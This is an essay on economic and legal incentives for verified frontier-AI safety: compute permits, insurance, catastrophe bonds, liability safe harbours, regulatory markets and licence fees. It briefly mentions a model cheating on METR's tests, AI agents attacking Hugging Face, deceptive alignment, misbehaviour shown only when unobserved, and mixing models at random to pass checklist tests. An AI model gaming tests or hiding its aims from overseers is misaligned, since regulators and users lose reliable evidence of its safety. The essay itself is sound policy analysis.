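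### Is there anything to count?

Computation is easy to count, but *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute a very imperfect proxy for risk, and argues that it should be used to pick out models for further scrutiny, not to decide how much risk is acceptable. Counting the computation used for safety research would also mislead, because it ignores timing. In Gan's model, computation used for safety early on does more good than the same amount used later, because the knowledge it produces protects against more of the danger still to come. A company that sold credits for last month's safety work and promised to replace that work next month would therefore leave everyone worse off.

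The best reply is that a permit only has to limit something that regulators can check and that tends to rise with risk, even if it doesn't measure harm directly. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) supports using compute to find the models that deserve a closer look. The multiplier can then correct for some of the difference between compute and risk. Christoph points to bank regulation, which requires banks to hold more capital against riskier loans.

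But that precedent also shows how the weights can go wrong. Before the 2008 crisis, a bank typically needed $8 million of capital to hold $100 million of ordinary corporate loans, but only $1.6 million to hold the same amount of top-rated mortgage securities. Banks and investors bought huge amounts of these securities, but many of the ratings, which the issuers had paid for, proved badly wrong. A compute permit would probably work better as a rough limit on the total than as a precise price for each developer's risk. Credits for different kinds of improvement would still have no common unit.

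### Can one developer's caution make up for another's risk?

Critics of offsets argue that nothing can compensate for a catastrophe. The law doesn't let people offset a murder, and if a model causes the deaths of millions, it doesn't help that its developer had paid another company to be careful.

However, developers would be trading risks before any harm had happened, and a cut in one developer's risk can offset a rise in another's. Suppose two developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 3.96%. If one cuts its risk to 1% and sells the credit to the other, whose risk rises to 3%, the combined chance is 3.97%, almost the same as before. If the first developer could cut its risk much more cheaply than the second, the trade would save money that could pay for more safety.

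The trade works only if the cut in risk is real. If only 16% of it is real, the average for the carbon credits that Probst and colleagues studied, the combined chance rises to about 4.8%. Nobody could correct that mistake after a catastrophe. The trade also doesn't account for who bears the risk, since people near a badly protected power station gain little if another company's model is less likely to help make a bioweapon.

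A regulator could reduce these problems by allowing trade only above a minimum standard. In the American market for sulphur dioxide permits, a power station could buy permits to emit more, but it still had to respect limits that protected the air nearby. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer could not use credits to release a model that failed a test for the most dangerous capabilities. Trading would apply only to smaller risks, where a mistake would do less harm.

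### Would developers have done it anyway?

A credit for something a developer would have done anyway wastes money, and in a trading scheme it can also do harm. Suppose a carmaker already planned to fit efficient headlights. If the government pays it a bonus for them, taxpayers lose money but emissions stay the same. A tradable credit would raise emissions, because another carmaker could buy it and sell more polluting cars.

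This objection mostly doesn't apply to permits. A regulator that caps total computation doesn't need to know what developers would otherwise have done, as long as the cap is below what they would have used. For credits, the regulator could use a published standard that becomes stricter as safeguards improve. It could also cancel a share of every credit to allow for measures that developers had already planned, but it would have to guess how large that share should be.

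### Would there be enough buyers and sellers?

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) observes that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. Five companies with two runs each would need permits only ten times a year. With so few trades, the price could be volatile, and a rich developer could buy permits to keep them from a competitor. If a rival needed ten permits for its next run and each cost $5 million, buying those ten would cost $50 million. If delaying the rival for a few months were worth more than that, the purchase would be profitable even if the buyer never used the permits.

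A market can work with fairly few companies. A couple of dozen large carmakers sell cars in the United States, yet Tesla earned about $2.8 billion in 2024 from selling regulatory credits of various kinds. A regulator could limit how many permits one company may hold, make unused permits expire, and sell new ones at regular auctions with a minimum price. Auctions would work even if developers rarely traded with each other.

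Instead of allowing trading, the regulator could charge a fixed fee for each unit of computation, adjusted by the same multiplier. At $5 million a unit, the developer in the earlier example would still save $20 million by earning the better rating, and nobody could buy up the supply of credits. But the fee would not limit total computation, so developers that expected large profits might pay it and train as much as before.

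## Can insurers and investors price verified safety?

An insurer that covers an AI company risks its own money on how safe the company's systems are. It builds the premium from the chance of a loss (p), the size of the loss (L) and a margin for costs, profit and uncertainty (m):

premium = p × L × (1 + m)

If an insurer estimates a 2% annual chance of a $10 million loss and adds a 40% margin, it charges a premium of $280,000 a year. If an assessor verifies controls that halve the chance of loss, the premium falls by $140,000. That is the most the company would pay for the check if a lower premium were its only benefit.

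At Brundage and colleagues' rough prices, even a basic AAL-1 audit costs at least $300,000, which is more than it would save on this policy. If the possible loss were $50 million, the saving would be $700,000 and the audit would pay for itself.

The discount also depends on the false-pass rate. Suppose half of an insurer's clients have good controls and a 1% chance of a loss, and the other half have a 3% chance. A perfect check would earn the careful clients the full $140,000 discount. If the check passes 95% of careful clients and 20% of careless ones, those that pass have an average risk of about 1.35%, and their discount shrinks to about $91,000. Clients that fail would pay about $404,000, which gives them a reason to look for an insurer that doesn't ask for the check.

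A check like this moves money from careless clients to careful ones, but it prevents losses only if some clients improve their controls to earn the discount.

### What insurers sell and what they exclude

Many AI losses fall under "silent cover", insurers' term for policies that neither include nor exclude AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 report by Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, describes insurers' exposure to AI agents as largely unpriced. It puts more than 90% of that exposure in silent cover, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, lists the main policies affected as cyber, directors' liability, general liability and technology errors. The founders of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells specialist AI cover, co-wrote the report.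 PYMNTS notes that some in the industry call the warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products.

Insurers are now replacing silence with explicit cover or explicit exclusions. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. The specialist products include:

| Seller | What the policy covers | Status |
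|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | A model performing worse than its seller guaranteed | On sale since 2018 |
| Armilla | Liability for AI errors | Launched in April 2025, limit raised to $25 million in January 2026 |
| AIUC | Harm caused by AI agents | Up to $50 million, tied to AIUC's own standard |
| Coalition | The cost of responding to faked audio or video | Announced in December 2025 |
| HSB, part of Munich Re | Small businesses' liability for AI | Launched in March 2026 |

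CFC added AI cover to its intellectual-property policy in September, after a similar move by Beazley, according to McGee's *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage* (2026).

By contrast, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. W. R. Berkley filed a much broader "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of liability policy. Leung and colleagues found that, of the public positions on whether a product covers a particular threat, 53% claimed cover, 28% were silent and 20% excluded it. They relied mainly on public descriptions rather than contracts, so they treat 53% as an upper limit.

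Exclusions could encourage verification more than discounts. A company whose ordinary policy excludes AI has to go to a specialist insurer, which can insist on a check. Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) reports that Armilla tests models for weaknesses before covering them and refuses anything related to medical diagnosis or mental health. A company that can't sign a contract without insurance may care more about being refused cover than about $140,000.

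### A certificate that comes with insurance

AIUC links verification to insurance most directly. Its standard, AIUC-1, sets 51 requirements for AI agents in areas such as password security, human oversight and the isolation of risky code. Outside testers attack the agent every quarter. When the coding platform Lovable earned the certificate in August 2026, its customers also got cover through Lloyd's of London against the failures the standard is meant to prevent, according to *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026).

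ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, was the first company to use an AIUC-1 policy. AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) says that certification puts a system through more than 5,000 simulated attacks, and that insurers use the results to judge the risk.

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, compares this with the issuer-pays model of bond ratings. He adds that the vendor picks its auditor and decides which agent to submit, and that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent". AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would cost AIUC money directly.

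Leung and colleagues class AIUC as a managing general agent, a firm that sells policies on behalf of insurers that supply the capital. Such firms usually earn commission, while the insurers bear most of the losses. A run of bad claims could lead those insurers to drop AIUC, but that penalty is weaker and slower than paying the claims itself would be.

Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC, at its launch, promised prices that would reflect how safe each system is. Testing that promise would require comparing premiums and claims for similar agents with and without certificates, and no such figures seem to be public. The nearest evidence is a modelling study, *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu et al., 2026), which used 1,000 records of coding agents at work. Controls based on those records cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. This suggests that insurers could get useful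 information from an agent's logs, although the losses were modelled, not taken from insurance claims.

### Did cyber insurers make companies more secure?

Cyber insurance is the best available test, because insurers have sold it for more than two decades and the risk is similar. For most of that time it did little to improve security. In 2019 Sasha Romanosky and colleagues examined the pricing rules that American cyber insurers had filed with state regulators. Some insurers charged a flat rate. Others based the price on a client's revenue or assets, and only some of these adjusted it for the client's security. Several had so little data that they used competitors' prices. A 2021 study by RUSI, a British defence think tank, concluded that cyber insurance had improved security less than policymakers had hoped.

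Then ransomware made careless clients expensive to insure. Claims on standalone American cyber policies used up about 73% of premiums in 2020, up from an average of 42% over the previous five years. By the end of 2021, prices had more than doubled in a year, and insurers were refusing clients that lacked basic protections such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Many companies adopted these protections to get cover.

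It is harder to show that the insurers' demands reduced attacks. In 2023 the broker Marsh McLennan compared clients' security questionnaires with their insurance claims. Companies that automatically applied secure settings to their computers were about six times less likely to suffer an incident. Those with multi-factor authentication across all their critical data were only 1.4 times less likely. But companies that take one precaution tend to take others, so these ratios may overstate what each control achieves.

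Insurers also relied heavily on clients' own answers. In 2022 Travelers went to court to cancel the policy of a manufacturer, International Control Services, after a ransomware attack. The manufacturer had said that it used multi-factor authentication, but according to Travelers, it did so only for its firewall. The two sides agreed to void the policy. An insurer that can dispute a claim has less reason to pay for a check beforehand, and the client may learn that its controls were inadequate only when it makes a claim.

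Insurers can raise safety standards when losses are frequent enough to hurt them financially and let them learn which precautions matter. AI agents that invent refund policies or leak customer records could soon produce enough claims for this, but attacks on power stations will hopefully be too rare.

### Would an insurer pay for the audit?

Bauer (2026), in *Insuring the Fallback*, gives a reason to doubt that insurers are the natural choice to pay auditors, despite their stake in accurate audits. He models professional firms, such as radiology groups, that let AI do the work and rely on staff to catch its mistakes. Clients can't see whether the staff are still good at this, so a competent firm promises to pay damages, a promise that would cost an incompetent firm more.

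The firm insures part of the pledge. If the insurer charges everyone the same, competent and incompetent firms pay equally for the insured part, and the pledge says less about competence. The pledge costs an incompetent firm more than a competent one by

t × D × Δρ × [r + (1 + λ)(1 − r)q]

Here t is the chance that the AI makes a provable mistake, D is the pledge, and Δρ is how much more often competent staff catch mistakes. The firm keeps a share r of the risk, and λ is the insurer's margin. The precision of the insurer's audit, q, is the chance that the audit reveals which kind of firm this is.

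In Bauer's invented scenario, t is 0.15, Δρ is about 0.67, r is 0.4 and λ is 0.25. On a $1 million pledge, the gap is about $40,000 without an audit and $115,000 with a perfect one, so the audit makes it much harder for an incompetent firm to copy a competent one.

Yet an insurer acting alone chooses an audit precision of zero, meaning no audit. Suppose it bases its price on the average firm in the profession, while only competent firms find the pledge worth making. Without an audit, claims use up 26 cents of each premium dollar. A perfect audit would show that these clients deserve a lower price, at which claims would use up 80 cents, so the insurer would be paying for an audit that cuts its profit. If it already charges competent firms the right price, an audit would cost money and bring it nothing.

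A precision of 0.065 would be best for the insurer and the firms together, and counting the clients' benefit raises the ideal to 0.080. Both figures rest on made-up audit costs. The important results are that both are above zero and that the insurer would not reach them alone.

The result depends on incompetent firms not buying insurance, so the insurer loses nothing by failing to identify them. An insurer that sells to careless AI developers would lose money on them, so it has a reason to identify them. Bauer's main model doesn't include AI developers. It also rules out screening applicants, although Armilla screens its applicants, and it has no rival insurer that could attract competent firms with a cheaper, audited policy.

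Even so, the model shows a weakness in the argument for having insurers pay for audits. An insurer gains from an audit only through the claims it pays and the prices it charges, while much of the benefit goes to the audited company and its customers. Insurers may still have less of a conflict of interest than a company that hires its own auditor, but they will probably buy too little auditing unless someone else shares the cost. Bauer suggests requiring insurers to disclose how they check their clients, so that a careful firm could choose to pay for a stricter check.

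### Why the worst harms are hard to insure

Insurers have too little data to price rare, large losses. Suppose five frontier developers operate for ten years without causing a blackout. By the rule of three used for clean test runs, those 50 company-years are compatible with a yearly blackout risk of up to about 6% per company. For a $10 billion loss and a 40% margin, the premium could reasonably be as high as $840 million. If the true risk is 0.1%, the premium should be $14 million.

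Safety tests might narrow that range, but the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re says benchmark results fall short of what insurers need, according to Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market*. Past claims may also be a poor guide to new models. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* points out that even after an incident, it can be hard to reconstruct what an agent did and why.

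**Correlated losses.** Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 of the $280,000 policies. If losses are independent, it expects about 20 claims costing $200 million in total. It collects $280 million in premiums, which would cover the claims in about 97 years out of 100. Now suppose every client uses the same AI model and a flaw in it would hit them all. The expected loss is still $200 million, but the insurer now has a 2% chance of losing $10 billion. To cover that loss, it would need about $9.7 billion of spare capital. If investors wanted a 5% annual return, the capital alone would cost $486 million a year, far more than all the premiums.

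A flaw in one AI model could lead to claims from many insured companies at once, which Leung and colleagues consider the one really new problem in AI insurance. None of the products they studied publicly offers to cover that risk. Auditing each client's own controls wouldn't help much, since the client bought the flawed model from someone else.

**Harm beyond a company's assets.** Suppose a developer worth $5 billion has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer can lose at most $5 billion, so its own expected loss is $5 million a year. Full cover priced 40% above the expected harm would cost $140 million a year. No developer would buy that voluntarily, so it would gain nothing from a discount for verified safety.

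Present limits are far below these sums. AIUC's $50 million limit is a thirtieth of the $1.5 billion that, according to EconoFact, Anthropic agreed to pay in 2025 to settle a copyright case. It is 0.05% of the roughly $100 billion in direct damage that Trout and colleagues think an AI catastrophe could cause. The comparison is a little unfair because AIUC insures businesses that sell or use agents, not frontier developers facing the worst risks.

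Trout and colleagues suggest that frontier developers could form a mutual, an insurer owned by its clients. American nuclear plants have a comparable arrangement. Each operator buys $500 million of private cover, and if an accident costs more, all of them contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. Developers that had to pay for each other's disasters would want to see each other's audits, though this would mean asking competitors to open their files. With only five members, a $100 billion loss would cost each one $20 billion, and no fund could compensate for a catastrophe that left few survivors.

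### Selling the risk to investors

A catastrophe bond passes the risk of a disaster to investors. They put money into a separate fund, and the company that wants protection pays them a yearly return. If a specified disaster happens, the fund pays the company and the investors lose some or all of their money. Otherwise they get it back when the bond ends. Insurers have long used such bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes, and Beazley sold one for cyberattacks in 2023.

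AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes bonds for frontier AI. It guesses that investors would lose 2% of their money in an average year and would want four to six times that amount on top, because nobody knows the true risk:

yearly payment = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

A developer would therefore pay $10 million to $14 million a year for $100 million of protection. With the insurer's 40% margin, covering the same expected loss would cost $2.8 million.

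This could make an audit more valuable. The proposal would tie each developer's payment to a Catastrophic Risk Index based on independent assessments. If an audit convinced investors that the expected loss was 1% instead of 2%, and they still wanted an extra return of five times the expected loss, the payment would fall from 12% to 6%. On $100 million, the developer would save $6 million a year, enough for several AAL-2 audits. The saving could be larger if the audit also made investors more confident in the estimate. But no such index exists, and nobody knows whether today's assessments predict catastrophes.

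A related proposal, for "AI risk bonds", models how investors would set the return. Let p be the chance of a payout, r what an investor gets back per dollar from a safe asset, R what the bond returns if nothing goes wrong, and a the investor's dislike of risk. The bond is just worth buying when

(1 − p)(1 − e^(−aR)) = 1 − e^(−ar)

Suppose the safe asset pays 4% and the investor's risk aversion, a, is 2. If p, the chance of losing the whole investment, is 2%, the investor wants a return of 11.7%. If an audit lowers p to 1%, a return of 7.7% is enough. When p is above 12.5%, no return would persuade this investor to buy. The auditor rates how the developer handles risk and how predictable the system is, and investors use those ratings to estimate p.

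Both proposals depend heavily on the trigger, the event that releases the money:

- **A court award** is accurate, but victims and investors may wait years for it.
- **A measurable event**, such as an AI system taking control of more than a set amount of computing power, allows a fast payout but may not match the real harm.
- **Total losses across the industry** avoid arguments over which company was responsible, but they weaken each developer's reason to be careful.

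The World Bank's pandemic bonds show that a measurable trigger can be a poor match for the harm it is meant to cover. An Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people, but the bonds paid nothing because the trigger also required at least 20 deaths in a second country.

Under the risk-bond proposal, developers would write their own triggers and investors would demand higher returns for bad ones. In the model, however, a trigger so narrow that it almost never applies lowers p and therefore the return investors demand. A careless developer with a narrow trigger could pay less than a careful one with a broad trigger, so investors' prices would be a fair guide to safety only if every developer used the same trigger.

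Prices would also reflect things other than safety. An AI disaster would probably drag down AI shares, so investors who own both those shares and the bonds would want a higher return on the bonds, because they could lose money on both at once. AI Frontiers argues that if the bonds failed to sell at plausible prices, this would suggest the risk is higher than developers or regulators had assumed. It could equally mean that investors don't understand the risk or already own too many technology shares.

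The first bonds would also be small. AI Frontiers estimates that five developers paying $10 million each could support $350 million to $500 million of protection, which would cover at most 0.5% of the losses from a $100 billion disaster.

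## What can governments offer in exchange for voluntary verification?

Insurers and investors reward a developer for safety only if its failures would cost them money. Governments can offer other benefits, such as protection from lawsuits, tax relief or public contracts, to developers that agree to outside checks.

### Protection from lawsuits

If someone used a model to black out a city, the victims could sue its developer for failing to take reasonable care. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that a developer could avoid such claims by passing an outside check. Dean Ball, who went on to advise the White House on AI, describes these steps:

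1. A legislature sets up a commission to license private certifiers that have technical and legal expertise and are independent of the industry.
2. A developer decides whether to join. If it does, its certifier audits it once a year against published safety and security standards.
3. While it holds a certificate, the developer owes no compensation in tort (the law of injury and damage) for harm that others cause by misusing its models.
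4. The developer loses this protection if it acts recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if the certifier withdraws the certificate because it has broken the standards.
5. The commission audits the certifiers from time to time, and can revoke the licence of one that was negligent.

The certificate covers the whole company, because developers now update their models almost weekly. The protection doesn't cover a developer's own use of its models, so OpenAI could still have faced claims over the attack its agents carried out on Hugging Face in July 2026.

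Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone. Fraud victims can't sue the phone company whose lines the fraudster used, and he thinks a developer can't reasonably answer for everything people do with a general-purpose intelligence. The comparison is inexact because a phone line only carries the fraudster's words, while a model might write the plan and can be trained to refuse. Ball also worries that judges and juries with no expertise would otherwise set the first safety standards, in whatever cases happened to reach them.

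Ball was a fellow at Fathom, which promotes independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government designates to assess AI systems. Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* describes a voluntary seal of approval, to which a state could add legal protection as a stronger incentive. California's SB 813 originally included this protection, but it was later dropped.

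### What the protection is worth, and who pays for it

The protection is worth the liability that a developer can expect to avoid:

value of protection = p × q × D

Here p is the yearly chance of serious misuse, q is the chance that a court would make the developer pay for it, and D is the damage. If p is 4%, q is 25% and D is $2 billion, the protection is worth $20 million a year, plus any savings on legal fees. The developer gains by joining if the audit and any extra safeguards cost less than that.

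Unless certification makes misuse less likely, the victims pay for this benefit. In the example, they can expect $80 million of damage a year. Without the scheme, courts would award them $20 million of that, but going by Ball's figures for American tort cases, about half would go to lawyers and other costs. The scheme costs victims the remaining $10 million a year, so certification has to cut the chance of misuse from 4% to 3.5% to leave them no worse off. They could still sue whoever misused the model, but they would collect only if they could find that person and the person had money.

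If the certifier wrongly passes a careless developer, the victims of any resulting harm bear the loss. The certifier may lose its licence, but Ball's plan doesn't require it to compensate anyone. The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which Ball cites as a more efficient alternative to the courts, also shields manufacturers from most lawsuits, but it pays victims from a tax on each dose. A levy on certified AI developers could fund similar payments.

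Ball would accept weaker protection. It could apply only to incidents that cause less than $500 million of property damage, so it would not cover the $2 billion loss in the example. With this limit, someone would also have to estimate the damage before a trial, and Ball says the law would have to name a neutral party to do this. Alternatively, the law could presume that a certified developer took reasonable care and let the victims try to prove otherwise. If that presumption cut the chance of losing in court from 25% to 10%, it would be worth $12 million a year.

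### Are the tests good enough?

Today's tests may be too weak to justify taking away anyone's right to sue. Ball himself writes that researchers don't fully understand how AI systems work or how to control them, and that they will probably never solve these problems perfectly. Arbel (2026) notes in *Catalytic Regulation* that scores on safety benchmarks tend to rise with a model's general capability, so a developer can appear to be making its models safer when it is only making them more capable.

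Ball answers that a certificate would show a heightened standard of care, though he doesn't expect it to guarantee safety. This answer is reasonable for misuse, which assessors can test for, but it would be much weaker for misbehaviour that a model shows only when unobserved.

The liability protection could be much broader than the evidence behind it. If a certifier tested only whether a model helps with cyberattacks, its certificate would still free the developer from claims that the model helped someone build a biological weapon. A legislature could avoid this by limiting the protection to claims about the kinds of misuse the certifier tested for.

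### What stops a race to the most lenient certifier?

Developers would choose their certifier, as Gujarat's factories used to choose their auditors. Under Ball's main safeguard, if a certifier lost its licence, all its clients would lose their protection, including those that did nothing wrong, so developers would have a reason to avoid a certifier known to be lax. He also suggests requiring certifiers' staff to sell their shares in AI companies and barring people who recently worked in the industry from certifiers' boards.

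The threat of losing protection if its certifier loses its licence may be too small to deter a developer from choosing a lenient certifier. In the earlier example, a developer that could get a new certificate within three months would lose protection worth about $5 million. If the certifier has a 10% chance of losing its licence each year, the expected cost to the developer is $500,000 a year, and a lenient certifier could easily save it more than that.

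Ball's framework doesn't specify whether developers would also lose protection for harm that had already happened. The threat would be much stronger if they did, but revoking one licence could then expose several careful companies to enormous claims, and the commission might be reluctant to do it.

### What earlier safe harbours achieved

Ohio has offered companies a safe harbour for cybersecurity since 2018. If hackers steal customers' data and the customers sue in tort, the company can defend itself by proving that its written security programme reasonably followed a recognised framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). When a framework changes, the company has a year to update its programme.

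It is hard to tell whether the law has made companies more secure. They don't have to register or pass an outside audit, so there is no count of how many have adopted a programme because of it. Court rulings on the defence also seem to be rare. Utah and Iowa have passed similar laws, which suggests that legislators like the idea but isn't evidence that it prevents breaches.

The American scheme for children's online privacy is closer to Ball's, because it relies on private certifiers under government supervision. Since 2001 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has approved seven safe-harbour programmes. Under the law, a website or app that follows an approved programme's rules counts as complying with the federal rule on children's data.

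In 2018 Irwin Reyes and colleagues tested thousands of free children's apps for Android phones and found that most were potentially breaking the federal rule. Apps from developers in the safe-harbour programmes were not clearly better, and on some measures they looked worse. A parent would therefore have learned little about an app's compliance from its developer's membership, though the comparison can't show what those developers would have done without the scheme.

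The FTC also supervised the certifiers lightly. TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals and ran one of the programmes, paid New York State $100,000 in 2017 to settle claims that it had not properly checked children's websites for trackers, yet it kept its federal approval. The FTC did not remove any programme from its list until 2021, when it removed Aristotle's. Its staff had warned Aristotle that it might not be monitoring its members properly, and Aristotle had already decided to withdraw. If an AI commission revoked licences as rarely, developers would have little reason to fear it.

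### Compulsory checks with a choice of checker

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) restate a proposal they first made in 2019. A government would decide what outcomes it wants, license several private regulators, and require companies to buy regulation from one of them. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would be one of the companies required to buy regulation.

| | Ball | Fathom | Hadfield and Clark |
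|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | No | No | Yes |
| Who sets the goals? | Mainly the private certifier | The government | The government |
| Who chooses the methods? | The private certifier | The IVO | The private regulator |
| What does the developer gain? | Protection from claims over misuse | A seal, and perhaps legal protection | A choice of regulator |

A voluntary certifier can only withhold its certificate, but a private regulator could fine its clients or make them change their systems. Private regulators would compete for clients on cost and efficiency. In theory, they could not win clients by accepting worse results, because each would have to meet the government's targets to keep its licence.

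Hadfield and Clark's main example for frontier AI is the danger that models will help people make biological weapons. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer must hire a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks models to find their weaknesses. A group of experts would license companies whose testing justifies high confidence that a model won't help terrorists make such weapons. The group would develop more specific criteria as it gained experience.

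The plan depends on whether the government can tell if a regulator is doing its job. For self-driving cars, it could compare the number of accidents with a target. If the target is one serious accident per million miles and a regulator's clients drive 100 million miles, the government should expect about 100 serious accidents, so 150 would be a clear warning. Biological attacks are too rare for such a comparison, so the government would have to judge the quality of each regulator's tests instead.

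According to Hadfield and Clark, a Chinese technical standard for generative AI requires models to refuse at least 95% of the test questions they should refuse and no more than 5% of those they should answer. A simple numerical target like this is easy to check, but a model that answers one dangerous question in 20 would pass.

Another problem is that frontier AI may have too few companies. If two regulators split five developers three to two, the smaller one would lose half its clients when a single developer left, so it would be under great pressure to keep both happy. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that competition is hard to sustain in such a small market. They also argue that a government would find it easier to supervise five or ten regulators than 1,000 AI companies. But with only five frontier developers, a government could supervise them directly with about the same effort.

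They warn that governments may neglect oversight. Credit-rating agencies faced no formal government oversight before the 2008 crisis, and American aviation officials had too little money to supervise Boeing's safety work properly before two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed. A regulatory market would still need public money, technical staff and officials willing to revoke licences. Governments would also have to reward vigilance rather than the number of violations caught, for the reasons in Bova and colleagues' model.

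### Tax credits, contracts and medals

Yonathan Arbel, a law professor, uses the term "catalytic regulation" for rewards that encourage safety without requiring it. He thinks they suit the United States, where there is little political support for strict rules. The rewards also leave victims free to sue.

Arbel proposes, among other things, a tax credit for safety research, modelled on the credit for developing drugs for rare diseases in the Orphan Drug Act of 1983. Hundreds of such drugs have won approval since then, but the Act also gave their makers seven years of exclusive sales, so the credit can't explain all of the approvals. Arbel argues that even rich companies may need an incentive to spend more of their money on safety. He says OpenAI promised a safety team 20% of its computing power and gave it 1% or 2%.

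Developers could relabel ordinary research as safety work to claim the credit. Arbel replies that developers already have strong incentives to invest in capabilities, so risking their reputation to divert a modest subsidy would be irrational. But a developer could also claim the credit for safety work it would have done anyway. If a 20% credit leads a developer to raise its safety spending from $200 million to $220 million, the government pays $44 million for $20 million of extra research. A credit only for spending above the previous year's level would cost $4 million, but developers could then cut their spending one year to earn more credit the next.

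Arbel would also give customers a tax credit, perhaps 10% of what they spend, for using certified AI services. Foreign services could qualify too, so the credit could encourage developers abroad to meet the standard, just as tax breaks for efficient appliances led Korean manufacturers to redesign their products. His list of properties to certify includes resistance to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well to hide its real aims. Nobody can reliably test for this, so the credit would have to start with properties that are easier to test.

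Government contracts could be a larger reward. Arbel's "AI Safety Charter" would give developers with a good safety record priority in government purchasing, faster security clearances and access to government data. If priority raised a developer's chance of winning a $500 million contract from 30% to 40%, and the developer expected a 20% profit margin, its expected profit from that contract alone would rise by $10 million.

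Arbel also proposes a presidential medal for safety research and a public leaderboard. As evidence that recognition works, he cites workplaces in a voluntary federal safety programme, which have injury rates about 50% below their industry's average. But workplaces generally need a below-average injury rate to join, so much of the gap may have existed before they joined. He also argues that a company can't consistently fake its way to the top of a leaderboard, but GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests is a reason to doubt that.

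### How to make careless developers stay away

Any of these rewards would attract careless developers too. If a test passes 20% of unsafe systems and costs nothing to take, a developer with an unsafe system might as well try. Ten independent attempts would give the developer an 89% chance of passing at least once.

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, propose charging a fee that makes such attempts unprofitable. A developer pays C to enter and can earn at most R if it gets a licence, so it should expect to lose money if its chance of passing is below C/R. Suppose the fee is $50 million, the licence is worth $100 million, and the test passes 95% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones:

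| Developer | Expected value of the licence | Fee | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | $95 million | $50 million | $45 million |
| Unsafe | $20 million | $50 million | −$30 million |

Only a developer that thinks it has a better than even chance of passing would enter. Singh and colleagues use a fee of 15 and a maximum value of 250 in one of their experiments. That fee would keep an unsafe developer out only if its chance of passing was 6% or less. The fee has to rise with the value of the licence. If the licence in the example were worth $1 billion, the unsafe developer, with its 20% chance of passing, could expect $200 million from it and would pay the $50 million fee.

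The value of the licence can also vary with the model's test results, so that the developer in effect bets its fee on them. Suppose a model must refuse more than 90% of dangerous requests, and the licence starts out worth the $15 million fee. Each refusal raises its value by 10%, and each dangerous answer cuts it by 90%. After 25 requests, the expected value of the licence is about $129 million for a model that refuses 99% of the time, still $15 million for one that refuses exactly 90%, and about $1 million for one that refuses 80%.

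A fee could also improve Ball's scheme, where the protection is worth most to the developers that deserve it least. In the earlier example, it was worth $20 million a year to a developer with a 4% chance of serious misuse, and it would be worth $60 million to a careless one with a 12% chance. If the test passes 95% of careful developers and 20% of careless ones, a careful developer can expect to gain $19 million a year by applying and a careless one $12 million. Charging $15 million a year to apply would therefore deter only the careless developers. If the test passed more than about 32% of careless developers, no single fee could deter them without also deterring careful ones.

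Singh and colleagues prove that the mechanism works perfectly only if any random mixture of failing results also counts as a failure. A checklist often breaks this condition. Suppose a developer must refuse at least 90% of requests about cyberattacks and at least 90% of those about biological weapons. One of its models refuses 100% of the first kind and 85% of the second, and another does the reverse, so both fail. If the developer sends each request to one of the two at random, it refuses 92.5% of both kinds and passes without improving either model.

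A regulator could instead judge a weighted average of the two scores, but then good protection against cyberattacks could make up for poor protection against biological weapons. The regulator could also widen the definition of failure to include such mixtures, but this would exclude some developers that meet the original rule. Regulators worried about catastrophes would probably want developers to pass every test, and this mechanism usually can't enforce that without one of these compromises.

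Singh and colleagues tested their ideas on simulated data and on a program that classifies pictures of birds, not on frontier models. They also assume that developers act rationally. But a developer that sincerely overrates its safeguards would pay the fee and apply, and only the test could keep it out.

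## Do voluntary schemes in other industries become mandatory?

Some voluntary schemes become mandatory, so a company that volunteers for checks today could later be legally required to undergo them. Others have stayed voluntary for decades or collapsed. Economists have opposing theories about whether a voluntary scheme makes a law more or less likely, and the historical record doesn't show which is right.

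### Preparing for a law, or preventing one

A voluntary scheme can make it easier to introduce a mandate. It gives legislators a written standard to copy, trains assessors, and shows what compliance costs. It can also give participating companies a reason to lobby for a mandate. If one company spends $10 million a year on a voluntary check and its rival spends nothing, a law that makes both pay for the check removes the first company's disadvantage at no extra cost to it.

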